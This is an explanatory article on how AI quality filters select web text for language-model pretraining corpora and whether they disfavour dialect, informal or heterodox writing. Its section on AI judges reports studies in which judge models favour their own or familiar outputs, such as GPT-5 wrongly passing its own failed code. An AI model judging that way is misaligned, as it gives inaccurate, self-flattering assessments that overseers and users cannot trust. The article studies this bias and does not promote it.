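# Conventionality bias in AI-filtered training data and its effect on epistemic diversity

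## How do AI models decide what goes into a training corpus?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text on which they first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most of that text comes from the web. Developers discard most web text with simple rules, then use other AI models to score what remains, and keep, drop, tag or rewrite each page according to its score. The scores should reflect quality, but a page might also score low because it is unusual. Its author might write in a minority dialect, dissent from a common view or defend an idea that most experts reject. If accurate and informative pages often score low for this reason, models learn from a narrower range of human thought than the web contains.

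The usual raw material for a training corpus is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has grown since 2007. Its crawler started from a crowdsourced list of addresses, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) dates to 2008, so the archive was a partial sample of the web from the start. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from the snapshots made before 2023.

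Much of the crawl is text that nobody would choose to read, such as navigation menus, keyword lists for search engines, gibberish and repeated cookie notices. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that basic filtering produced clearly better small models. Filtering also helps developers who can afford to train on only part of the crawl, because they want the text that teaches a model most per token. This advantage may not last. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that large enough models, trained for long enough on a small sample of the crawl, did better with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions.

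### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a beekeeper's hobby site has a page on how to keep a hive alive through the winter. The page contains eight paragraphs of advice, surrounded by a menu, a cookie notice, an advertisement and a comment thread. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, documented the route such a page would take into its corpus, Dolma 3, in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of the same name.

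First, a program strips the code from each web page and tries to separate the main text from menus and notices. Li and colleagues raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points just by replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with text from a better extraction program.

The Olmo developers then apply rules to discard pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that repeat themselves. A small classifier guesses each page's language, and the developers keep only the English pages. Rules like these concern the form of a text. Penedo and colleagues, who built the FineWeb corpus at the company Hugging Face, delete a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in a punctuation mark, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The beekeeper's paragraphs pass easily, but a poem or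 a chat log might not. Penedo and colleagues also tried an older, stricter rule that drops every line without closing punctuation, but they abandoned it because it removed around 30% of all tokens. Most of these stages also keep or discard whole pages, so good advice can be lost because it appears on the same page as a messy comment thread. *FLUX* (2026) describes a rival pipeline designed to reduce this loss.

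The developers then deduplicate the text, keeping one copy of the beekeeper's page if other sites have copied it. They find exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text, then look for near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, and finally cut long passages that recur across the corpus.

Toxicity filters differ a good deal between corpora. C4, an older corpus, leaves out any page that contains a word from a list of bad words, so one obscenity in the comments would exclude the whole page. Dolma 3 uses a blocklist of web addresses instead. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German corpus in which a profanity filter removed only about 1% of the pages that reached it.

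A model scores the page for quality only at this stage. The Olmo developers first sort pages into 24 topics and then rank them by score within each topic, in twenty tiers, so a beekeeper's page competes with other pages on the same topic and not with physics lectures. The rank determines both whether a page is included and how often it is repeated. In one example in *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times. A page that closely matches the filter's criteria for quality therefore gets several times the weight of a page that barely passes.

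The table follows Dolma 3's web pages from the crawl to the final training mix, with the counts from *Olmo 3*.

| Stage | Pages left (billions) | Share of the crawl | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 | 100% | |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% | 33% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 3.9% | 77% |
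| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% | 99% |
| In the final mix, after quality scoring and topic balancing | 3.15 | 1.2% | 33% |

The 1.2% reflects several stages of selection, not just an AI model's quality scores. Most pages are removed before quality scoring, many because they are not in English. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. Deduplication mostly removes copies whose content survives elsewhere. About a third of the distinct English pages that reach quality scoring enter the final mix, and this is the figure that bears on conventionality. Even that drop has other causes, since the developers also shift the balance of topics towards science and software and stop at about six trillion tokens.

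Other corpora discard more text at this stage. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, keeps 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. The amount kept depends heavily on the minimum score. FineWeb-Edu requires a score of three out of five, and a threshold of two would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus that starts from FineWeb. In one German snapshot scored on a similar scale, a threshold of one left 48% of the words, a threshold of two left 17%, and a threshold of three left 4%.

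Some developers now label pages instead of, or as well as, discarding them. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including reasoning depth, commercial bias and the country discussed, and released over three billion labels. Anyone building a corpus from them can choose which properties matter. Other developers rewrite pages. The Olmo developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions for a later phase of training. The new model therefore learns partly from text written by an older model, which could create a feedback loop between generations.

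### Four kinds of model-based filter

Quality filters that rely on a model differ mainly in where their idea of quality comes from.

One kind of filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. The developer trains a small model on trusted text, runs it over each page and keeps the pages whose words it predicts easily. CCNet, a 2019 pipeline, used a model trained on Wikipedia. Idahl and colleagues object that fluent nonsense scores well on this test, while valuable but unconventional material such as code, conversation and technical writing scores badly.

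Another kind of filter learns from examples. The best-known case is the one used for DCLM, a corpus that Li and colleagues built to compare filtering methods. They trained fastText, a very simple classifier that sorts texts by their words and word pairs, on roughly 400,000 documents. Half came from a reference set, the sample of text that a filter is taught to treat as good. The other half were random crawled pages that had already passed the usual rules. They then used the classifier to score every page in the pool by its resemblance to the reference set, and kept the top 10%.

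That reference set has two parts. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The other consists of questions and their highest-voted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the set contains no Wikipedia and no books. The Olmo developers use the same two sources and add two collections of chatbot conversations. How high the beekeeper's page ranks therefore depends on how much its wording resembles a chatbot's answer or a popular explanation on Reddit.

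Li and colleagues chose this reference set because models trained on the data it selected averaged 41.0 across 22 benchmark tasks, against 35.7 when Wikipedia was the reference set. They also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use in picking out good training data. In this literature, "quality" means, in practice, whatever raises benchmark scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the pages that a classifier of the same design ranked highest and lowest. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text that is not in question-and-answer form, as poor because its bad examples were ordinary web pages. This evidence comes from outliers and does not show how many good articles are ranked too low.

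A developer can also use an AI judge, a large language model prompted to rate text, which needs no examples. One such method, AskLLM, asks a model whether a document is helpful for training. In a smaller comparison by Li and colleagues, it scored 28.6, behind perplexity filtering at 29.0 and the fastText classifier at 30.2, while rules alone scored 27.5. The greater obstacle has been the computation a large model would need to process billions of pages, but that obstacle is shrinking. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours with one of their small models, though they needed 3,936 graphics processors.

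The most common solution is to have an AI judge label a sample of pages, then train a small classifier that needs little compute to imitate the labels. Idahl and colleagues call this the dominant approach since 2024. For FineWeb-Edu, the dataset that established it, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 web pages from zero to five for educational value. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those scores and tested it on the rest. With a pass mark of three, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of its passes that Llama had also passed with the share of Llama's passes that it found. The test used no human grades, so a preference in Llama's scoring would count as correct, and the classifier adds errors of its own.

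The instructions to Llama build up the score point by point:

- A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even amid advertising.
- It earns a second for touching on matters relevant to education, even if it fits educational standards poorly or is disorganized.
- The third point, which decides admission, requires a coherent page that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
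- A fourth goes to pages that resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial, in a clear and consistent style, at a level no higher than grade school.
- The fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching at that level, easy to follow and free of complex or non-educational material.

Penedo and colleagues deliberately aimed for a basic level so that the judge would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. Their instructions cover suitability for the classroom in detail, but they include no explicit criterion for whether a page is true and give no credit for originality. The beekeeper's advice could be excellent and still score below three points if it reads like talk between people who already keep bees. The filter still had the effect they wanted, as accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC,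 a set of school science questions.

### Who uses these filters

The two designs have spread well beyond the corpora that introduced them. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus for which Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, labelled 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity before small classifiers took over the labelling. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) applies FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale to Romanian. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained multilingual versions of the classifiers on the results. Standards developed for English pages can now determine what enters a corpus in languages their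 designers never considered, although the researchers found no harm on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

The leading laboratories do not publish their filters, so their methods are much less clear. Penedo and colleagues describe curation as a closely guarded trade secret, and Li and colleagues note that details of training sets have become rare even for models whose weights anyone can download. According to Penedo and colleagues, the private corpora behind Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 also relied on classifiers for educational content, which hints at a common practice. Outsiders cannot test those classifiers, so audits of filtering cover open corpora.

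### What would count as conventionality bias

Conventionality bias is a possible fault in these filters. A filter has this bias if it keeps a smaller share of text that departs from the dominant form, viewpoint or belief than of conventional text that is equally accurate and informative. The term is descriptive and is not an established measure.

The beekeeper's page could be unconventional in form, giving the usual advice in Scots or forum slang. It could be unconventional in viewpoint, arguing in plain standard English against a law that makes keepers register their hives. Or it could be unconventional in content, making a heterodox claim, one that most experts or most sources reject at the time, such as that colonies do best if nobody treats them for parasitic mites. A page can be unconventional in one of these ways without the others, so a filter that works on word patterns might reject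 the page in Scots but accept the claim about mites if it is written in standard textbook prose.

Text can score low for reasons other than bias. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of pages in standard English and 10% of pages in some dialect. If people use the dialect online mostly for greetings and jokes, a filter that selected only for information would produce the same gap. To show bias, a researcher has to compare texts with the same content, such as the same advice written in standard English and in the dialect.

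Heterodox claims are harder to compare with conventional ones because a claim and its denial cannot both be accurate. A filter that removed false claims would be useful even if most of them were also unpopular. Bias is easier to see in how a filter treats heterodox claims that turned out to be true. In the mid-1980s, a page arguing that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers would have been right, though it contradicted nearly every medical source. If a filter rejected that page but kept equally accurate and informative pages of accepted medicine, the difference would be conventionality bias.

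## Why would a quality score favour conventional writing?

A quality filter can mark down dialect or dissent even if its developers have nothing against either. Perplexity filters and classifiers trained on examples both compare a page with other text, so the page's score depends on what that other text contains. The two methods make different comparisons and score unusual writing differently.

### Perplexity and unfamiliar words

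To calculate perplexity, a developer runs a language model through a text and records how probable the model considered each token before reaching it. For a text x of N tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. The expression inside the outer brackets is the cross-entropy, or average surprise per token. If a model gives every token in the text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50, the same as if it picked at random from 50 options at each step.

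Because the formula averages logarithms, a few very improbable tokens can outweigh many probable ones. Suppose the beekeeper writes a ten-token sentence in standard English, and a model trained on English Wikipedia gives each token a probability of 1 in 50. A Scots version replaces two tokens with "dinnae" and "yer", and the model gives each of these a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity rises from 50 to about 126, though the advice is the same.

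*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained models of this kind on Wikipedia in 48 languages. Each model predicted a token from the four before it, so an unfamiliar word also made the next few words harder to predict. The researchers then split the web pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Journalism and other well-written text landed in the best third. The worst third contained keyword lists, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as blog comments that read like speech and jargon-filled posts from specialist forums. The researchers kept this third because they thought some of it could be useful. The score did track something of value, since word representations trained on the best third of the English pages scored 77.9 on a test of analogies, against 62.0 for the worst third.

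*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, provides direct evidence that dialect raises perplexity. It compared tweets in language associated with African American users with tweets in language associated with White users. Perplexity was higher on the African American tweets at every model size, and the gap did not close as the models grew. But different people also tweet about different things, so dialect might not explain the whole gap.

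*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) dealt with this problem by comparing texts with the same meaning. Across recent open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, tweets in African American Vernacular English had a median perplexity 2.89 times that of human rewrites in standard American English. Replacing about one character in twenty at random in the standard tweets had a smaller effect, raising their perplexity 2.33 times. For texts that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects, the ratio ranged from 1.46 for Chicano English to 4.92 for Singaporean English.

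Yang did not test a filter, and these models were trained on much broader text than Wikipedia. A model trained only on Wikipedia would probably have seen less dialect and might show a wider gap. Perplexity per token is also an imperfect measure of how conventional a text is. When Yang put the standard tweets into alternating capitals, their perplexity fell to 38% of its original value, perhaps because the models split such words into short pieces that are easy to guess.

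The penalty depends on the text used to train the scoring model, which a developer can change. Dunn (2024), in *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, expected a model trained on Wikipedia to exclude many relevant documents from under-represented populations, and instead trained a separate model for each combination of language and country with at least five million words. Swiss German pages, for example, were compared only with other Swiss German pages. This filter removed about 6 billion of 219 billion words.

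### What an ideal classifier measures

Perplexity under one model measures how well a text fits the reference set, but not how common such text is elsewhere. Moore and Lewis (2010) account for both in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*. They wanted to find sentences in a large news corpus that would help a model predict debates in the European Parliament. They trained one model on debates and another on a random sample of the news, then scored each sentence by the difference between its cross-entropies under the two models. When they selected sentences by perplexity alone, the best selection used 36% of the corpus, and a model trained on it had a perplexity of 124 on unseen debates. Selecting by the difference lowered this to 101 with less than 7% of the corpus.

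A classifier like the one behind DCLM makes much the same comparison. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of finding page x in the reference set (HQ stands for high quality) and p_LQ(x) the probability of finding it among ordinary web pages. If a developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of each, the ideal score is the probability that the page came from the reference set. Bayes' rule gives

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

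Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score rises whenever the likelihood ratio, r, rises, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by r. If a developer keeps every page above some percentile, as Li and colleagues do, the ranking alone determines which pages stay.

The table gives invented probabilities for three kinds of page, in chances per million.

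| Kind of page | In the reference set | On the ordinary web | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar recipe | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Explanation of an obscure bee parasite | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Winter hive advice in Scots | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The parasite page and the Scots page are both rare on the web, but the parasite page scores highest and the Scots page lowest. An ideal classifier therefore does not penalize rarity itself. The Scots page scores low because pages like it are even rarer in the reference set than on the web. A perplexity filter trained on the reference set would use only the first column of numbers and rank the recipe highest.

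For a classifier, "conventional" writing is writing that resembles its reference set. A chatty forum post is ordinary web writing, but it will score badly if the reference set contains few chatty posts. An unpopular argument may score well if it is laid out like the reference documents. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) calculated how much each word contributes to the DCLM classifier's score. The words that raised it most included "Why", "Answer:", "assistant." and "Question:", which are typical of the layout of a chatbot's training examples and don't indicate whether a page is correct.

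Real classifiers fall short of the ideal. If neither set of training examples contains any Scots, a classifier scores a Scots page by the features it shares with other pages, and that score could be too high or too low. The derivation also does not apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier is trained to predict an AI judge's grades for classroom usefulness.

### Why filtering works

Developers often think of the reference set as the data they would train on exclusively if they had enough of it, so they look for web pages that resemble it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025).

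They built several filters with different reference sets, including chatbot answers, scientific papers and blogs, mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The design was much like DCLM's, but the classifiers worked from 384 numbers summarizing each document instead of from its words and word pairs. The researchers then trained models with 350 million parameters on various top-scoring fractions of the web pages. Every selection was large enough that no page had to be repeated.

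As Nait Saada and colleagues kept smaller fractions of the pages, the models' loss on the reference set (their average prediction error per token) fell and then rose again for most reference sets. Loss should keep falling if a filter selects text that resembles the reference set. With OpenOrca, a collection of chatbot answers, and KnowledgePile, the scientific collection, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. Accuracy on ARC-Easy still generally improved as the filters got stricter, apart from a dip under the strictest mathematical filter. Loss and accuracy improved together throughout only when ARC-Easy was the reference set.

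The likelihood ratio explains the U-shaped loss curve. Some reference documents look much like ordinary web pages, so their ratio is low, and a strict threshold removes the web pages that resemble them. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set as well. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by dividing the reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth, and the average across all ten was U-shaped. The top tenth was also the most useful part for ARC-Easy. Further training on it improved a larger model's score, while further training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

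Nait Saada and colleagues also tried a method that resamples web pages to match the reference set as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on classifier-filtered pages, but did worse on ARC-Easy. The researchers concluded that quality filtering is about "removing the 'bad', not imitating the 'good'". They made this point in the closing paragraphs of the original version and later retitled the paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

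This finding is partly reassuring, because a page can pass the filter without closely resembling the reference set. But a classifier gives a page a low score when it is more typical of the web than of the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that reference documents resembling the web are probably worse, since so much of the web is noise. That is plausible for spam and broken text, but personal and colloquial writing is also typical of the web, and their experiments did not examine it separately.

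They also tested whether the scores measure general quality. They reasoned that if one body of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should predict the messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself. This mostly held when they created messy text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but it did not hold for classifier scores. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a model trained on that 5%. The researchers suggest that the middling pages may have been more diverse, and they conclude that the scores reflect similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

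Length was one superficial feature that was easy to identify. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them favoured short pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this preference, but using shorter web pages as the negative examples did. Similarly, until Moore and Lewis corrected for length, their likelihood ratio selected mostly very short sentences and did no better than random selection.

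### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

A more direct test for a preference in style is to change how a page is written while keeping its content the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, to add nothing, and to stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

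The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from the two Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The mean FineWeb-Edu score also rose in each of the 26 subject areas that the researchers examined. The three classifiers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three build on the same small language model.

At the usual pass mark of three, rewriting reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 6% of pages, letting in pages that had originally scored two or less. The paper's abstract gives about 7%, but its main text gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

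Rewriting may also have made some pages clearer. Those pages would deserve a higher score, because FineWeb-Edu's criteria reward coherence. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese training data, used similar rewriting and described it as "improving clarity and structure".

The examples that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz published suggest that clarity is not the whole explanation. A cheerful review of a cup of tea was already easy to follow, but its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when it was rewritten with a heading and the reviewer became "the user". The score of a page inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, though the poem was the same and the page taught nothing new. A page describing a classroom activity on binary code already read like teaching material, and its score hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

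Three examples are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers could have separated style from clarity by asking people to rate the clarity of both versions, or by rewriting the pages in clear but informal prose. The rewriting also gave every page a language model's phrasing, which might raise scores for a different reason if AI judges favour predictable text.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 pages for educational value, using FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the AI judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the problem starts with the judge rather than the small classifier that imitates it.

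The judge probably inflates the scores of ordinary pages by less than the gap suggests. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled them evenly across the judge's scale. Most web pages score low, so an even sample contains unusually many high scores. Some of those are high by mistake, and a second rater would tend to mark them lower. Inflating every page's score equally would also not favour any style, and the 0.77 figure does not distinguish between styles.

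### Small gaps and strict thresholds

Even a slight preference for one style can have a large effect when a filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages. Suppose a corpus contains formal pages and chatty pages that are equally accurate and informative. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but the chatty pages score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. The two distributions overlap so much that a random chatty page would outscore a random formal one about 42% of the time.

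The table shows what happens at three thresholds. The last column assumes that chatty pages make up 10% of the corpus before filtering.

| Formal pages kept | Chatty pages kept | Chatty retention as a share of formal retention | Chatty pages' share of the filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 76% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 57% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 46% | 4.9% |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row. The effect grows because a bell curve falls away faster towards its end, so a small shift removes a larger proportion of the pages that remain. Developers use strict thresholds. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of the pages they scored, and the strictest filter that Mohri and colleagues tried left 2.1% of their original pool, though rules probably account for part of that loss. Repeating the highest-scoring pages, as the Olmo developers do, adds to the effect. A threshold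 that put 5% of the formal pages in the most repeated tier would admit only 2.6% of the chatty ones.

The result depends on the shape of the curves. If the spread of scores were 30% wider for the chatty pages than for the formal pages, the strictest threshold in the table would keep 3.5% of the chatty pages and only 2% of the formal ones, even though the chatty pages have a lower average score. Unusual writing may well vary more than conventional writing. An audit therefore has to count the pages that pass the threshold the developer used, because a difference in average scores is not enough to show which pages a filter removes.

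## Do AI judges prefer text they find familiar?

Some researchers suspect that AI judges, which are themselves language models, give higher marks to text they can easily predict. A judge follows written instructions, so in principle it can give full marks to a page with unusual wording. But if the researchers are right, filters trained on an AI judge's scores, such as FineWeb-Edu's, could bring back some of the penalty that perplexity filters impose on unusual writing.

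The suspicion that AI judges prefer familiar text grew out of research on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own answers. A model can usually predict its own answers easily, so a preference for familiar text would look like self-preference. It would also benefit anyone else who writes predictably.

### The original experiment

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed this explanation and tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two chatbots. Eight models judged the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human verdicts in favour of its own answers but with only 42.5% of the verdicts against them. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models, three of which slightly underrated their own answers.

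To test for familiarity, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each answer under the judging model. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer in each group. The human votes control for quality. If predictable answers are simply better, people should favour them as strongly as the judge does.

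Four of the six models in this test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. Several Llama models, including Llama 3.1, showed the same pattern in another test.

The familiarity test covered six judges but not GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. The test also did not control for length or style, so any feature that is common in predictable answers and that judges like more than people do would produce the same result. In one example, when a user asked for a list of blue items, people preferred a plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began with a disclaimer that it could not see the user's surroundings. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow their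 own policies, which is a different explanation from predictability.

### Corrections and partial replications

Much of the self-preference in earlier studies may have been guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied questions where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, so any vote for its own answer was a mistake. When they replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, judges often voted for the replacement too. This general confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies.

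The result weakens the case for self-preference more than the case for the familiarity hypothesis. If judges favour any predictable text, they should also favour another model's predictable wrong answer, and the replacement test would subtract that preference along with the guesswork. Roytburg and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on tasks that a program could mark, by counting how often a judge passed work that had failed. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, against 1.9% for code by unrelated models. Because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, the researchers also counted only tests that both GPT-5 and a comparably able model had failed, and GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code at least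 five times as often.

They then sorted the outputs by perplexity for nine open models. If familiarity were the only cause, a judge would treat its own work and other models' work alike when both were equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures on the coding benchmark and 1.03 times as likely on a medical one. On a test of following instructions the ratio was 0.94, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. So familiarity does not seem to explain all of the bias, although outputs within a quarter still vary in perplexity and the results for the other quarters were too uncertain to help.

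*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) replicated this more directly, comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

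*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored all the sets without being told which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets a higher average score. After the researchers adjusted for each set's quality and each judge's harshness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

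Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against familiarity as an explanation, because each model had recognizable selection habits and its own sets should have been the most familiar to it. But they did not measure perplexity, and every set drew on the same sentences, so their experiment provides little evidence about how a judge treats unfamiliar wording.

It is unclear whether better models make fairer judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that larger models tended to show less self-preference. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality across 20 models and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more so.

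### Human stories and AI stories

Corpus filters mostly score human writing, so a comparison of human and AI stories is more relevant than a comparison between chatbots. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 short stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 from five recent AI models. Llama-3.3-70B scored each story individually, from one to five, on 11 qualities. The researchers also gathered ratings from 115 people, and told neither them nor the model who had written each story.

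The AI judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality. On novelty, it gave AI stories an average of 4.90 and human stories 4.20. The human raters gave them 3.18 and 3.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They saw a clear difference on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and favoured the AI stories on both.

The judge's scores on all 11 qualities, including surprise, also fell as perplexity rose. Human ratings fell slightly with perplexity too, so this result supports the familiarity hypothesis less strongly than it might seem. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity. Part of the overall pattern may therefore arise because AI stories are easier to predict than human stories and score higher for other reasons.

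The human ratings are also a weak control. Each story received about two ratings on average, and 91% of the raters were native speakers of Italian. Raters could read every story in English or Italian, but an AI model had translated the human stories. Those who chose Italian read human plots in AI prose, which could have hidden differences that the judge detected in the English versions.

### Does post-training create the preference?

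Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, tends to make the model's writing more uniform. It might also teach the model to reward uniform writing when it acts as a judge, especially since the human preference data used in post-training favours familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from one stage of training to the next.

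Models from every stage wrote very short stories on ten prompts. Post-training made the stories more predictable. Average surprise per token, calculated with the other family's base model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

The researchers then had each model judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family. They read off the probability that the model would name each story as the better one, and averaged over both orders of presentation. For each judge they fitted the equation

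p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability of picking the first story, and surprise is the cross-entropy from the perplexity formula. The last term controls for length, so b measures how much predictability affects the judge's choice between equally long stories. A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story. For the OLMo-2 base model, b was −0.057, and the stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40. Multiplying the two gives a shift of about 2.3 percentage points towards the more predictable story.

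A judge that cannot tell good writing from bad would still produce a value for b, so the researchers added a competence check. They paired original stories with copies that had their words shuffled, and required each judge to prefer the original at least 80% of the time. The table shows the results by training stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers ranked by preference.

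| Judge | b when asked which is better | Prefers intact story when asked which is better | Prefers intact story when asked which is more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, preference training | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
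| Zephyr, preference training (final) | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Post-training barely changed b for OLMo-2, and it may have moved Zephyr's judges slightly away from predictable stories. When asked for the more creative story, every post-trained judge failed the check, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think this model took "creative" to mean "unusual", which would bias it in the opposite direction from the one expected.

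With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers calculated that the preference for predictable stories could have increased undetected by up to 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. An increase of 2.7 points would roughly double OLMo-2's original preference, and both limits may be too low because intervals based on so few prompts can be too narrow.

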